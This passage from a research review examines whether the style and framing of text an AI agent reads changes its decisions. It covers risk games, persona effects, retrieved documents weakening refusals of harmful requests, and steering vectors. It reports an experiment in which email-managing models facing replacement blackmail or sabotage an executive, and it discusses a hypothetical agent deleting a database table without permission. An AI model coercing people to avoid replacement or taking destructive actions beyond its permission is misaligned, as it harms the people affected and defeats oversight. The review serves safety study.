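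Schulz and Scheuber also repeated the experiment on four newer models. In all four, scores rose after trauma narratives and fell after relaxation. In the original data, the vacuum-cleaner manual had also lowered scores after a trauma narrative, but it did not in the new runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell further after relaxation than any model had forecast. They consider this worth investigating inside the model, but do not take it as evidence of a state.

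They then audited 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or try to induce comparable conditions. None of the studies of text-trained machines used a test that could rule out this explanation. In one of these studies, by Wekenborg and colleagues, a mindfulness text more than halved the models' emotion ratings even though nobody had induced an emotion for it to relieve. Two language models classified the studies and no person checked their work, which is a weakness of the audit.

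What a questionnaire result predicts depends on whether the agent was in an emotional state or was continuing a familiar pattern of text, though the distinction makes little difference to someone whose table has been deleted. A story about an ambush leads naturally to a question about feeling tense, but not to a decision about a database. A large change in the questionnaire answers therefore gives little reason to expect a change in database decisions, unless something inside the model links them.

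### Emotional images and a risky stock

The best evidence in this group that emotional material can change a risky choice comes from a study that used pictures, *Memory and Generative AI* (Zheng, 2025; not the Zheng who led the greeting-card experiment). It tested eight GPT models, the newest from the GPT-5 family, on repeated choices between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that paid either $10 or −$10. A good stock had a 75% chance of paying $10, and a bad one had a 25% chance. Each model played 100 games of six rounds. It was not told whether the stock was good or bad, but it saw the stock's result after each round.

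Before each choice, the model saw one of 691 pictures and described the memories it brought to mind. According to the instructions, the picture had nothing to do with the investment. Ten human volunteers had rated each picture from very negative to very positive. Models chose the stock about 40% of the time after the most negative pictures and 52% after the most positive.

The models also estimated the probability that the stock was good, and these estimates stayed around 50% whichever picture they saw. Zheng concludes that the pictures changed the models' willingness to take a risk, not their beliefs about it. If so, emotional tone can affect a decision without changing the model's understanding of the facts, as a genre effect would require.

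That conclusion is weakened because the models gave their probability estimates after choosing and seeing the latest payoff. A picture could have made a model briefly more optimistic about the stock, and the new payoff could then have corrected its estimate. Asking for the estimate between the picture and the choice would settle this, although the question itself might affect the choice.

Some of the pictures also brought money to mind. In one example, after seeing a joyful man with piles of cash, the model wrote about strong past returns on Apple shares and then bought the stock. Its own argument for buying was therefore in the context window just before it chose. But financial reminders cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared with pictures of sport and terrorism, though not with pictures of weather.

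More stock purchases were not better decisions here. Zheng puts the share of stock choices that a rational investor would make at 44%, but the calculation appears to treat the probability that the stock is good as the probability that it pays $10. A stock that is 75% likely to be good pays $10 with probability

> 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

which gives an average payoff of $2.50, less than the bond's $3. An investor who cared only about the average payoff should buy only when the stock is more than 80% likely to be good. Under the published rules, that happens in 25% of the rounds after the first. The models took more risk than this even after the most negative pictures, and cheerful ones moved them further from the best policy.

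The results for written cues were less clear. Zheng trained versions of GPT-4o-mini on either positive or negative invented texts, some of them financial news and some restaurant reviews. The models then chose whether to buy a stock, either with nothing to read or after reading a news item or a review. On average, reading something first lowered stock purchases by about 5 percentage points, and positive texts had no clear separate effect. The version trained on negative restaurant reviews bought the stock 46% of the time with nothing to read, 36% after a positive review and 26% after a negative one. Because these models had extra training designed to change their outlook, an ordinary agent might respond differently. Still, reading a text had an effect separate from its tone, as it did for biased answers in 2023.

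### Do models have a stable appetite for risk?

Researchers can attribute a change in a model's risk-taking to a story only if the model takes a fairly steady amount of risk without it. Recent experiments with poker and slot machines suggest different answers about how steady that amount is.

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models each play 30 sessions of Texas Hold'em poker, with 100 hands per session. They counted how often a model voluntarily put chips into the pot before the shared cards appeared. GPT-5.4 did so in about 45% of hands, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in roughly 18 to 23%. These gaps were larger than the variation between one model's sessions. When the models played each other instead of copies of themselves, GPT-5.4 became bolder, Gemini became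 more cautious, and the other four showed no significant change.

Models also responded differently to higher stakes. As the forced bets rose in three steps from 10 chips to 200, the share of hands that Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered fell by an average of almost 5 percentage points per step, while Gemini's share hardly changed. A steady rate can therefore mean that a model has a consistent policy or that it is failing to adjust to a risk when it should.

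Rong and colleagues used the same prompt throughout, changing only the cards, chips and other details of the game. Their results provide a baseline for one task with one prompt. They show that a model's risk-taking can be stable across deals and opponents, but not whether it stays stable when the wording changes or a story comes first.

Slot-machine experiments show that changing the rules can shift that baseline considerably. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 and a machine that paid three times the bet 30% of the time. It returned an average of 90 cents per dollar bet, so the best policy was to stop at once. When every bet was fixed at $10, the models went bankrupt in 0 to 3.1% of games. When they could bet anything from $5 to $100, they went bankrupt in 5% to 72% of games, depending on the model.

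A follow-up on Llama-3.1-8B found that nearly all of the increase in bankruptcies came from letting the model raise its stake after a loss. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games with a fixed stake of $70, in 5% when it chose one stake up to $70 and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose again before every round.

In a related investment game, telling models to set their own profit goal raised bankruptcies from about 19% to 36%, whereas telling them to maximise their reward made no clear difference. Lee and colleagues also showed some models a sample game in which a player kept raising the stakes, but this increased bankruptcies in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule. The sample is a short account of somebody else taking risks, much like the incident report about the deleted table, and the models mostly did not imitate it. Schulz and Scheuber point out that half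 of the slot-machine prompts in this study included a statement that the machine might have hidden patterns, and that the models' reasoning showed the most signs of an illusion of control under those prompts.

A model can therefore have a measurable baseline in one task without having a general appetite for risk. Letting one model revise its bets changed its bankruptcy rate by 80 points, while the effects of the most positive and most negative pictures on stock choices differed by 12 points. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that an experimenter who changes the available actions along with the story could easily mistake one effect for the other. Models also differ enough at poker that an average over several could hide a real effect in one of them.

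### From answers and bets to tool calls

None of these outcomes closely matches deleting a table without permission. In the public goods game, a larger contribution is generous but also exposes the agent to free riders, so it is unclear whether the cooperative stories made agents more or less willing to take risks. In the moral questions, a model judges an act that someone else has committed. It might judge the act correctly and still do something similar when a task calls for it, or judge it badly and never have the opportunity to do it.

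Zheng's investment game is the most similar in structure to the outage example, because it offers a safe option and a gamble. But the models were allowed to choose either, and all they could lose was a number in the conversation. In the outage example, the database's owner would bear the loss and has not agreed to the gamble. The safer option also involves contacting a person, which none of the games allowed. Developers train models to ask before doing something destructive, and that training could block an effect that appears in a harmless bet. The training could also fail when the agent is under pressure to finish, and a betting game would not reveal that either.

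The experiments also made the texts and pictures unusually prominent. Großmann and colleagues told agents that the story influenced them, and Zheng asked for memories before every choice. In the anxiety experiments, the passage came immediately before each question. An agent that finds a thriller in a search result is working on a task that gives it no reason to focus on how the thriller was written, and it usually makes several more tool calls before it acts. These differences probably make the published effects larger than those of incidental reading, although nobody has compared the two directly.

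Zheng's idea of measuring beliefs separately from choices would also work well in the outage task. After reading the thriller or the incident report, the agent could estimate the chance that a backup exists before deciding what to do with the table. If the thriller led to more deletions but the estimates stayed the same, a change in the agent's beliefs about backups could not explain the difference.

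## The same task told as a different story

Researchers can also tell the task itself as a story, changing the setting but keeping the available choices the same. Lorè and Heydari (2023) did this early on in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, using simple strategic games in contexts ranging from business and diplomacy to a chat between friends. If the tasks otherwise match, any difference in behaviour must come from the story.

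### Three investigations with one structure

Wang and colleagues' stories about a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a mansion theft each have four stages. The agent identifies the category of the problem, then the specific problem, then its source, and then the remedy. On each turn, it reads a document, talks to a character, runs a test or moves to another location. It can use each source of information only once per stage, and each stage has a turn limit. Between stages, the software clears the context window and passes on only the last answer.

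Each persona was a description, about 80 words long, of a way of learning, such as careful reading or a preference for conversation. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b played every combination:

> 3 models × 3 stories × 10 personas × 7 scenarios × 3 runs = 1,890 sessions

The table shows how the agents divided their actions, giving the lowest and highest of the three models' averages. The remaining actions were moves.

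| Share of actions | Disease outbreak | Computer fault | Mansion theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 21–27% | 52–63% | 36–46% |
| Talking | 29–39% | 6–8% | 14–21% |
| Testing | 3–6% | 4–7% | 14–19% |

All three models talked most in the outbreak, read most in the computer game and tested most in the mansion. Wang and colleagues call these tendencies narrative priors and think the models learned them from training text, where medicine is associated with consultation, computing with documentation and crime with forensic tests.

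### Dividing up the variation

To compare the effects of story and persona, the researchers split the variation in each measure, such as the share of reading, into parts due to the story, the persona, particular combinations of the two, and a remainder. For reading, talking and testing, the story accounted for 5 to 31 times as much of the variation (η²) as the persona did.

Personas still mattered a lot within a single story, where they explained up to 64% of the variation. In some cases, success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. These results are compatible because an analysis of one story leaves out the differences between stories. Suppose the story accounts for 80% of all variation. A persona effect that explains 64% of the remaining 20% is then about 13% of the total. A persona might also increase talking in one story and reading in another, and an analysis across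 all stories would attribute much of that effect to the combination of story and persona, not to persona alone.

A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, used 16 measures of an agent's behaviour to identify which story it had played, and was right at least 99.7% of the time. It did equally well without the measures for the shares of actions spent reading, talking, testing and moving. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the story affects more than the choice of action. But two of the remaining measures were talking and testing as shares of all information-gathering, so the classifier still had much of the same information.

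The computer game also has fewer characters than the others, five instead of seven, so agents have fewer chances to talk. This difference is too small to explain why GPT-4o's share of talking fell from 29% in the outbreak to 6% in the computer game.

### Did the agents have a good reason to change?

Wang and colleagues correlated how much an agent used each story's favoured action with whether it solved the case. Heavier use often went with failure, so they reject the explanation that agents talked more in an outbreak because talking works there.

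| Favoured action | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in the computer game | +0.35 | +0.32 | +0.34 |
| Talking in the outbreak | +0.18 | −0.29 | −0.13 |
| Testing in the mansion | −0.14 | +0.04 | −0.25 |

Four of the nine correlations are reliably positive and three are reliably negative. The other two, −0.13 and +0.04, are too close to zero to count as either. These results do not support the paper's statement that the habits hurt performance "more often than not".

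The negative correlations are also hard to interpret. Failure may cause the talking, because an agent that can't find the answer may keep interviewing people. A correlation within one game also shows only whether agents that talked more than usual did worse, not whether the usual amount of talking is too high. And a habit can be sensible even if it fails in a particular game. Anyone investigating a real outbreak should interview patients, and an agent can't know in advance that a game's designers put the answer on a poster. A better test would be to limit how much agents can talk in the outbreak game and see whether they solve more cases.

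### Codes, orders and a kitchen

Three follow-ups with GPT-4o tested how robust the story's influence was. In the first, Wang and colleagues replaced the verbs for the actions with codes such as ACTION_ALPHA. In the outbreak story, talking rose from 31% to 52% of actions, while reading fell from 29% to 4%. In the computer game, reading stayed at about 59%. In the mansion, testing rose from 18% to 32%, but that could be chance, with only seven sessions per story. A bias toward one code cannot explain the pattern, since the code for reading was rare in the outbreak and dominant in the computer game. The verbs were therefore not the cause, but replacing them left the agent's role, the setting and the names of things unchanged.

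In the second follow-up, the agent had orders to devote at least 60% of its actions to one activity, either reading, talking or testing. The ordered activity became more common in eight of the nine combinations of order and story. Its share still varied by 17 to 27 percentage points between stories, compared with 13 to 33 points without orders.

Only the order to run tests in the mansion had no effect. Wang and colleagues say the detective story had already raised testing as high as it could go. But tests made up only about 19% of actions there, far below the 60% ordered. The game, rather than its story, may have limited testing by giving the agent too few things to test, since it could use each only once per stage.

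The third was the kitchen game. The preregistered prediction about talking came true, but it was easier to meet than it sounds. Agents talked so little in the computer game that the average was only 17.7%. Two of the three original stories, the outbreak (28.6%) and the mansion (18.3%), also exceeded that average.

### Personas that carry over, and personas that don't

A classifier trained to recognise personas in one story identified them correctly in another 10.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Wang and colleagues argue that a persona carries over when its description names something the agent can do. For example, their sociable persona "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion", and talking is one of the agent's four possible actions.

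They tested this by rewriting the description without such words, so that "conversation" became "collaborative epistemic exchange". To measure the effect, they recorded how a persona's behaviour departed from the average in each story and correlated those departures between stories. A score of 1 means the persona changed behaviour in the same way in every story, and 0 means no consistent pattern.

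The rewrite lowered the score from 0.22 to 0.01, which is the 95% loss in consistency that the paper's abstract reports. However, when the experimenters shuffled the persona labels at random, 5% of the shuffles scored above 0.33, so the original 0.22 could have arisen by chance. Most of the drop also came from one pair of stories, the computer fault and the theft. A test of the drop gave p = 0.034, which is modest evidence that something changed. A second persona's score fell from 0.86 to 0.37, but elsewhere in the paper that persona scores about zero with GPT-4o, and the difference is unexplained.

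The rewrite changed the action words in the description and also turned its plain English into academic jargon, so either change could explain the weaker effect. Agents with the rewritten persona still talked more than average in all three stories, though by less than before.

Personas can have a large effect when they bear directly on the decision. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) simulated a hospital department in which seven agents discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. The case evidence stayed the same across runs, and only the personas of the agent chairing the discussion and its deputy changed. With no persona, the chair decided to operate immediately in 57% of runs. An autocratic chair did so in 93% and an avoidant one in 2%. Nearly all the chairs intended to operate eventually, so the personas mainly affected whether they ordered more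 tests first.

Choosing whether to operate immediately is much like an agent choosing whether to delete a table or ask first. The personas in this comparison included rules of conduct, such as ruling quickly, so part of the effect came from following those rules. When Bai and colleagues described only personality traits, the autocratic chair operated immediately in 77.5% of runs and the avoidant one in 15%. The autocratic traits alone made the chair act sooner, but it kept the backup plans that it had dropped when given the rules.

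Some other assigned traits barely affect behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), an agreeable persona made models describe themselves as far more agreeable but did not make them measurably more likely to give in to a user's opinion. The factor of 5 to 31 therefore applies to ten learning styles and three stories, not to personas and stories in general.

### A change of field is not a change of genre

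Wang and colleagues changed the agent's job, the field it worked in and the documents it read, which ranged from posters to server logs to witness statements. A test of genre alone would keep the engineer, the fault and the logs the same, and write the support ticket once as a thriller and once as a report. Nothing was at risk in the games either, since reading an unnecessary document harms nobody. The story was also the task itself, rather than a page the agent came across during other work.

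Other experiments with the same design do involve risky choices. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, gave five models three options with equal average payoffs: a certain half point, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two. When the story was about avoiding losses, the models took the riskiest option 85.6% of the time as the coach of a losing team, but 0.8% of the time in a maritime crisis. The stories imply different stakes even though the payoffs are the same. A team 15 points behind with two minutes left has little to lose by gambling, whereas escalation at sea could start a war, which isn't reflected in the points.

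Payne also ran one border dispute in both English and French, which comes closer to changing only the form. When facing a loss, the models never chose to escalate in English but did in 6.4% of the French runs. That 6.4% is only eight decisions, and the translation may have made escalation sound milder.

Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, had a model write 100 stories for each combination of topic, relationship and type of world. Every story contained a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The difference between real and imaginary worlds is fairly close to a difference in genre. On average, GPT-4o cooperated 59% of the time in both. But among allies in fifth-century politics, cooperation fell from 98% in the real world to 37% in an imaginary one, so it must have risen in other combinations. Genre may not explain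 the whole fall, because the real-world stories used historical figures whose conduct the model may already have known.

All three of these studies tested GPT-4o. Newer models respond less to stories when a choice comes with numbers. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) first measured how models chose between a sure amount and a fifty-fifty gamble when there was no story. They then added 21 contexts. Thirteen were realistic scenarios, and some of the others only named who would benefit or what the payoff was for. Of the 21 contexts, 10 shifted GPT-4o's choices and 13 shifted Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Only one, about investing a pension fund, shifted the choices of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, becoming more cautious in nine of the 13 realistic scenarios.

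Mikaelson and colleagues think many newer models are steadier because they calculate the average payoff and act on it. That would not help the agent with the full disk, which has no stated odds. In the same study, wording barely changed the models' choices when the prompt stated a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing. It had more effect when the model had to decide for itself whether the situation called for caution, as the agent would before deleting a table.

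### Trust, distrust and blackmail

One experiment, reported in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026), did measure harmful actions under different framings. The title refers to Arthur C. Clarke's explanation that the computer HAL killed its crew because it had received contradictory orders. Hryszko argues that training creates a similar conflict by teaching models both to please users and to suspect them.

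The model plays an assistant that manages a company's email. It reads that the chief executive is having an affair and that the company plans to replace the assistant with another system. Hryszko added one of three short passages to the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. The neutral passage described the company's offices and working hours. The trust passage described how colleagues had valued the model's judgement for 18 months, and the distrust passage described doubts about AI and an upcoming performance review. The table shows the share of replies that contained blackmail or another coercive act, such as sabotage or leaking secrets. Each cell covers 200 runs.

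| Model | Neutral | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.5% | 19.0% | 37.5% |
| Grok-4 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A few sentences about trust more than halved Gemini's rate of coercion. The neutral passage was the same length, so the amount of text can't be the reason. The distrust passage did not clearly increase coercion in any model, although the theory predicts an increase.

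However, the passages differed in their facts and all three used the same plain prose, so the experiment does not test genre. A model whose colleagues value it has less reason to see them as a threat. The trust passage also stated that the model was not being tested, but that probably does not explain the drop, since earlier work that Hryszko cites found more blackmail when a model treated the scenario as real. Because there was only one passage of each kind, some other detail of the wording could also be responsible.

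The passages changed what the models wrote in their private notes even where their actions stayed the same. Claude Opus 4's notes mentioned leverage or bargaining in 80% of neutral runs and 40% of trust runs, while its rate of coercion hardly changed. So if an agent reasoned differently after reading a thriller, that would not show that its actions had changed.

Hryszko ran another 600 trials on Gemini to see whether the effect depended on these notes. The trust passage reduced coercion from 42% to 20% when the model could write notes, and from 42.4% to 35% when it could not. Hryszko concludes that the passage needs extended reasoning to take full effect. But the two reductions differ by about 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18, so the difference could be due to chance. When Gemini could write notes, it did so in only 27% of the trust runs, compared with 70% of the neutral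 runs, which makes it less likely that the notes produced the effect.

The low rates in the other three models may partly reflect how well known the scenario is. Anthropic researchers published the original version in 2025, and developers may since have trained models to behave safely in it. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran that blackmail scenario and a related one about corporate espionage, and found no harmful action in 48 runs. When the baseline is zero, an experiment cannot detect a framing that makes agents safer, and it can detect one that makes them more dangerous only if the effect is large or there are many more runs.

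## Retrieval and answers to harmful requests

Several studies have tested whether looking things up makes a model more willing to answer requests it should refuse, such as questions about committing a crime. They are relevant to the question of genre because the model reads ordinary documents just before it decides what to do. But the researchers score replies to harmful requests, while in the outage example the user's request is harmless and the danger lies in a step the agent chooses for itself.

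### Does adding documents weaken refusals?

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. For each question in this study, a keyword search picked five Wikipedia paragraphs, and the prompt included an instruction to answer only from those. One safety classifier judged the replies, and two models judged the paragraphs. A set of five paragraphs counted as unsafe if both models flagged the same one. By that test, 94.7% of the sets were safe.

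The table gives the percentage of replies that were unsafe.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5 | 2.7 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5 | 11.7 | 49.2 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
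| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |

Across all questions, Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe replies rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and about 82% of those replies followed safe paragraphs. Gemma-7B's apparent improvement was probably just a result of being bad at using documents, since it also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs.

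Some of the unsafe replies used harmless facts for harmful purposes. One model turned an article on countering climate change denial into a speech promoting denial. In other replies, the model added its own knowledge despite instructions to use only the paragraphs provided.

The comparison changes two things at once, because the models were given both documents and an instruction to answer from them. An and colleagues suspect the instruction is part of the cause, since summarising sources is unlike the situations in which developers train models to refuse. They did not test the harmful questions with irrelevant paragraphs, so we can't tell from their results which property of the paragraphs mattered.

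*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), first released as *Safety Devolution in AI Agents*, compared models with no retrieval, with Wikipedia and with open web search. This is not the Yu who led the crime-story experiment. The agents could decide whether to search. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused in XSTest (200 unsafe prompts) and SafeArena (250 harmful web tasks). The study tested two web agents, and the web figures are for the one that used the same software as the Wikipedia agent.

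| Model | XSTest: none | Wikipedia | Web | SafeArena: none | Wikipedia | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96 | 68 | 55 | 90 | 62 | 67 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 98 | 86 | 88 | 82 | 65 | 62 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 98 | 79 | 78 | 88 | 63 | 61 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 95 | 81 | 79 | 86 | 57 | 57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 85 | 89 | 75 | 68 | 57 |
| Average | 97 | 80 | 78 | 84 | 63 | 61 |

On these two sets, nearly all of the decline in safety came with access to Wikipedia, and the open web lowered it by only about two more points, although the paper describes a steady decline as access broadens. Larger models also became less safe, but by a smaller amount. Gemma 3's refusal rate on SafeArena fell from 82% to 24% at one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and from 91% to 70% at 27 billion. Safety reminders in the agent's instructions usually recovered only part of the loss.

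In another test on Llama 3.2, a single retrieved document caused most of the change, while more documents and more accurate searches made little difference. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of retrieved text weakens safety. They did not compare against irrelevant documents either, and they acknowledge that the agents' instructions to search and answer may have pushed the models towards completing the task.

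### How the document reaches the model

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) separated some of these causes. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages, up to five per request. The pages ranged from those that warn against the act to those that directly help with it. Eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters answered the requests, and GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

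One factor they varied was how retrieval is built into the agent.

| Set-up | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Request alone, no page | 1.80 |
| Page pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| Agent fetches the page first and receives the request in a later turn | 2.44 |
| Agent receives the request, fetches the page and answers in one turn | 2.66 |

The share of answers rated unsafe, meaning a score of 3 or higher, rose from 28.7% with no page to 47.1% in the last set-up. Most of the rise occurred once the page was in the prompt, without any tool call.

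Nawal and colleagues call the gap of 0.22 between the last two rows commitment bias. They argue that a model is less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has acted on it by fetching a page. To check whether the extra turn alone explained the gap, they added a neutral exchange before the combined request. This accounted for only about a third of the difference. Five of six closed models showed a gap in the same direction, and DeepSeek-V3 showed the reverse.

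An agent that has just searched for "disk full" is also partway through a task when it reads the result. If commitment to a task works the same way when the task is harmless, a story pasted in before the task begins could affect the agent differently from the same story fetched during it.

### What the document is about

The other factor was the page's content. In the one-turn set-up, the average score was 2.91 with pages that directly helped with the harmful act, 2.25 with pages that opposed it, and 1.80 with no page. Nawal and colleagues call the increase from opposing pages the "Safe Source Paradox". In one case, Llama 3.1 refused to insert a false claim of genocide into an encyclopaedia article, but wrote the false passage after reading a fact-check that debunked the claim. The passage included reference numbers that did not come from the fact-check.

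The abstract describes the paradox as a 25% rise in harmful compliance. That figure is the increase from 1.80 to 2.25 on a scale that starts at 1, so it doesn't mean that 25% more replies were harmful. The true difference may also be smaller than the 0.45 between those scores. For all four Qwen models, the reported difference lies above the paper's 95% confidence interval, and the midpoints of the eight intervals average about 0.26. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch.

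The effect also depends heavily on the model. In the main results, opposing pages raised scores by an average of 0.70 in the four Qwen models and 0.20 in the other four. Among closed models, the rise was under 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and as high as 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those figures exclude requests for copyrighted text, for which opposing pages lowered the scores of four of the six closed models by 1.75 to 3.38 points. This is roughly the effect a reader would expect from a page about copyright enforcement.

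Nawal and colleagues think the paradox comes from relevance, because a page about a harmful subject, whatever its stance, leads the model to use what it already knows about that subject. In two Qwen models, about 90% of the three-word sequences in the affected replies did not occur on the page, so the models were not simply copying it. When the team substituted pages on other subjects, the average score fell from 2.66 to 1.72, slightly below the score with no page.

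### Can relevance be separated from style?

The swapped pages covered cash-machine crime, an illegal drug and a software flaw, and they included security warnings, forum posts and tutorials. Models that read this dangerous material in several styles did not become more willing to help with a different harmful request. The average for off-topic warnings was 1.70, almost the same as the 1.72 for all off-topic pages. This suggests that a permissive or technical style does not weaken refusals on its own.

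The scores may also be low because a model told to answer from an irrelevant page can reply that the page doesn't contain the answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, saw many such replies when they gave models random documents. One of Nawal and colleagues' conditions largely avoids this problem. Six models fetched an encyclopaedia article about bicycles and then received the harmful request with no instruction to rely on the article. Their scores averaged 1.74, compared with 1.80 for the same models with no page.

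Two further tests took opposite approaches. In the first, GPT-4o rewrote opposing pages to remove the harmful subject but keep the framing, replacing words about the subject with neutral placeholders and preserving the warnings and sentence structure. Nawal and colleagues then measured the probability that the reply would open like a refusal.

| What the model read | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
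| Nothing | 83% | 92% |
| Original page | 18% | 30% |
| Page with subject words masked | 65% | 81% |
| Unrelated page | 77% | 79% |

Masking the subject restored most of the lost refusals. With the masked page, one model was 12 points less likely to refuse than with an unrelated page, and the other was 2 points more likely, so the framing and sentence structure did little without the subject. The measure is rough because it counts openings such as "I" as refusals, though a compliant answer can also begin that way. The team also chose 50 requests per model that had shown the paradox, but another table in the paper lists only 26 and 28 such requests in the same pools.

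The second test kept the subject but removed most of the style by giving six models 400-word summaries, all written by GPT-4o, instead of the full pages. Harmfulness was 0.58 points higher with the summaries than with no page, and 0.92 points higher with the full pages. About two thirds of the effect remained without the original wording. The other third could be due to style, but the summaries were also shorter and less detailed.

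However, relevance does not fully explain the effect. Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave five small open models Wikipedia articles that were on the subject of a harmful question but did not contain the answer. Three of the models gave about as many unsafe replies as they did without documents, or fewer. Phi-4 gave slightly more, and only Qwen2.5-7B gave considerably more. All five gave unsafe replies most often when an article contained the answer. Half of Nawal and colleagues' open models also belong to the Qwen family, so their averages probably overstate how much relevance alone affects other models.

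The way a prompt presents the same text can also matter. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro samples of reckless advice about money or sport, then asked it broader questions, many on unrelated subjects. Under 1% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they showed harmful values or advice, when the samples appeared as documents to consult. The rate was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the same samples appeared as example answers in a repeated prompt-and-response pattern that the model then continued. Several other models showed no such gap. A retrieved page is normally presented as a document, so this result is some reason to doubt that the page's manner would spread to unrelated decisions.

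None of these experiments rewrote a relevant page in another genre while keeping its facts. Nawal and colleagues compared pages with different attitudes, but they point out that those pages also differed in publisher, length and vocabulary. The evidence shows that style has little effect when a page is off topic, but it doesn't establish how much style adds when the page is relevant.

### From harmful requests to ordinary tasks

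All three versions of the outage page are about deleting a table to free disk space. If relevance explains most of the change, an agent might delete more often after reading any of them than after reading about bicycles, with little difference between the thriller and the incident report. Comparing the thriller with a manual on another subject could then make an effect of relevance look like an effect of genre. Even a faithful rewrite could change relevance slightly, because a thriller says more about the engineer's nerves and less about the database.

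It is unclear whether relevance has this effect when the request is harmless. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues gave 250 harmless prompts to Llama 3.2 and found no clear difference in the safety of its replies, which averaged 4.39 out of 5 without retrieval and 4.45 with web search. Retrieval can also make a model too cautious. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, examine how harmful text in retrieved documents can lead a model to refuse a harmless request. Neither result is about a model taking a dangerous step during a legitimate task.

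The installation that Cuadros and Maiga describe is the closest thing to a reported case of style causing a deployed agent's behavior, but it does not establish that the thread's style was responsible.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the outage example because it measured what agents did. The agents kept records of how they had completed harmless tasks and retrieved up to three of them when a new task arrived. The new tasks were still harmful requests. On a set of browser tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37% of these requests without records and 51% with them. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 48% to 64%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17% to 22%. Longer system instructions, matched in length to the records, changed each model's rate by at most one percentage point.

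Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the change to the records showing an agent that carries on until the job is done. When they added records of refusals, unsafe actions fell, but the agents also refused more harmless tasks. Part of the increase in unsafe actions reflects greater ability rather than greater willingness. In a household simulation, 18 to 39% of the cases that turned unsafe did so mainly because the records helped the agent format its commands correctly.

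These records read like procedures, but the control text differed from them in both content and form, so the experiment cannot show that form caused the difference in results. It does suggest a different risk in the outage example. Every version of the page shows an engineer deleting a table and the service coming back, and an agent could follow that example whether the page is written as a thriller or a log.

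## Personas and emotions represented inside the model

The experiments described so far compare what a model reads with what it then writes or does. Other researchers have measured what happens inside the model. Their results suggest that a thriller's style alone could affect a later tool call, either by shifting the model's persona or by activating its representation of an emotion such as fear.

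### Finding a direction and steering along it

At each layer of a language model, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. These work like coordinates, so a direction in this large space can correspond to a trait or an emotion. To find one, researchers run the model on texts that show the trait and on similar texts that don't, average the activations for each group, and subtract:

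> v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Suppose there were only two numbers instead of thousands, and frightening stories averaged (5, 2) while neutral ones averaged (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0), so the first number tracks fear and the second doesn't. Researchers can then measure how far a new text lies along this direction. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations as it works:

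> h → h + c × v

Here h is the activations and c is the strength of the push. A negative c pushes the model away from the trait. The subtraction cancels only what both groups of texts share, so if all the frightening stories also took place at night, v would partly represent darkness.

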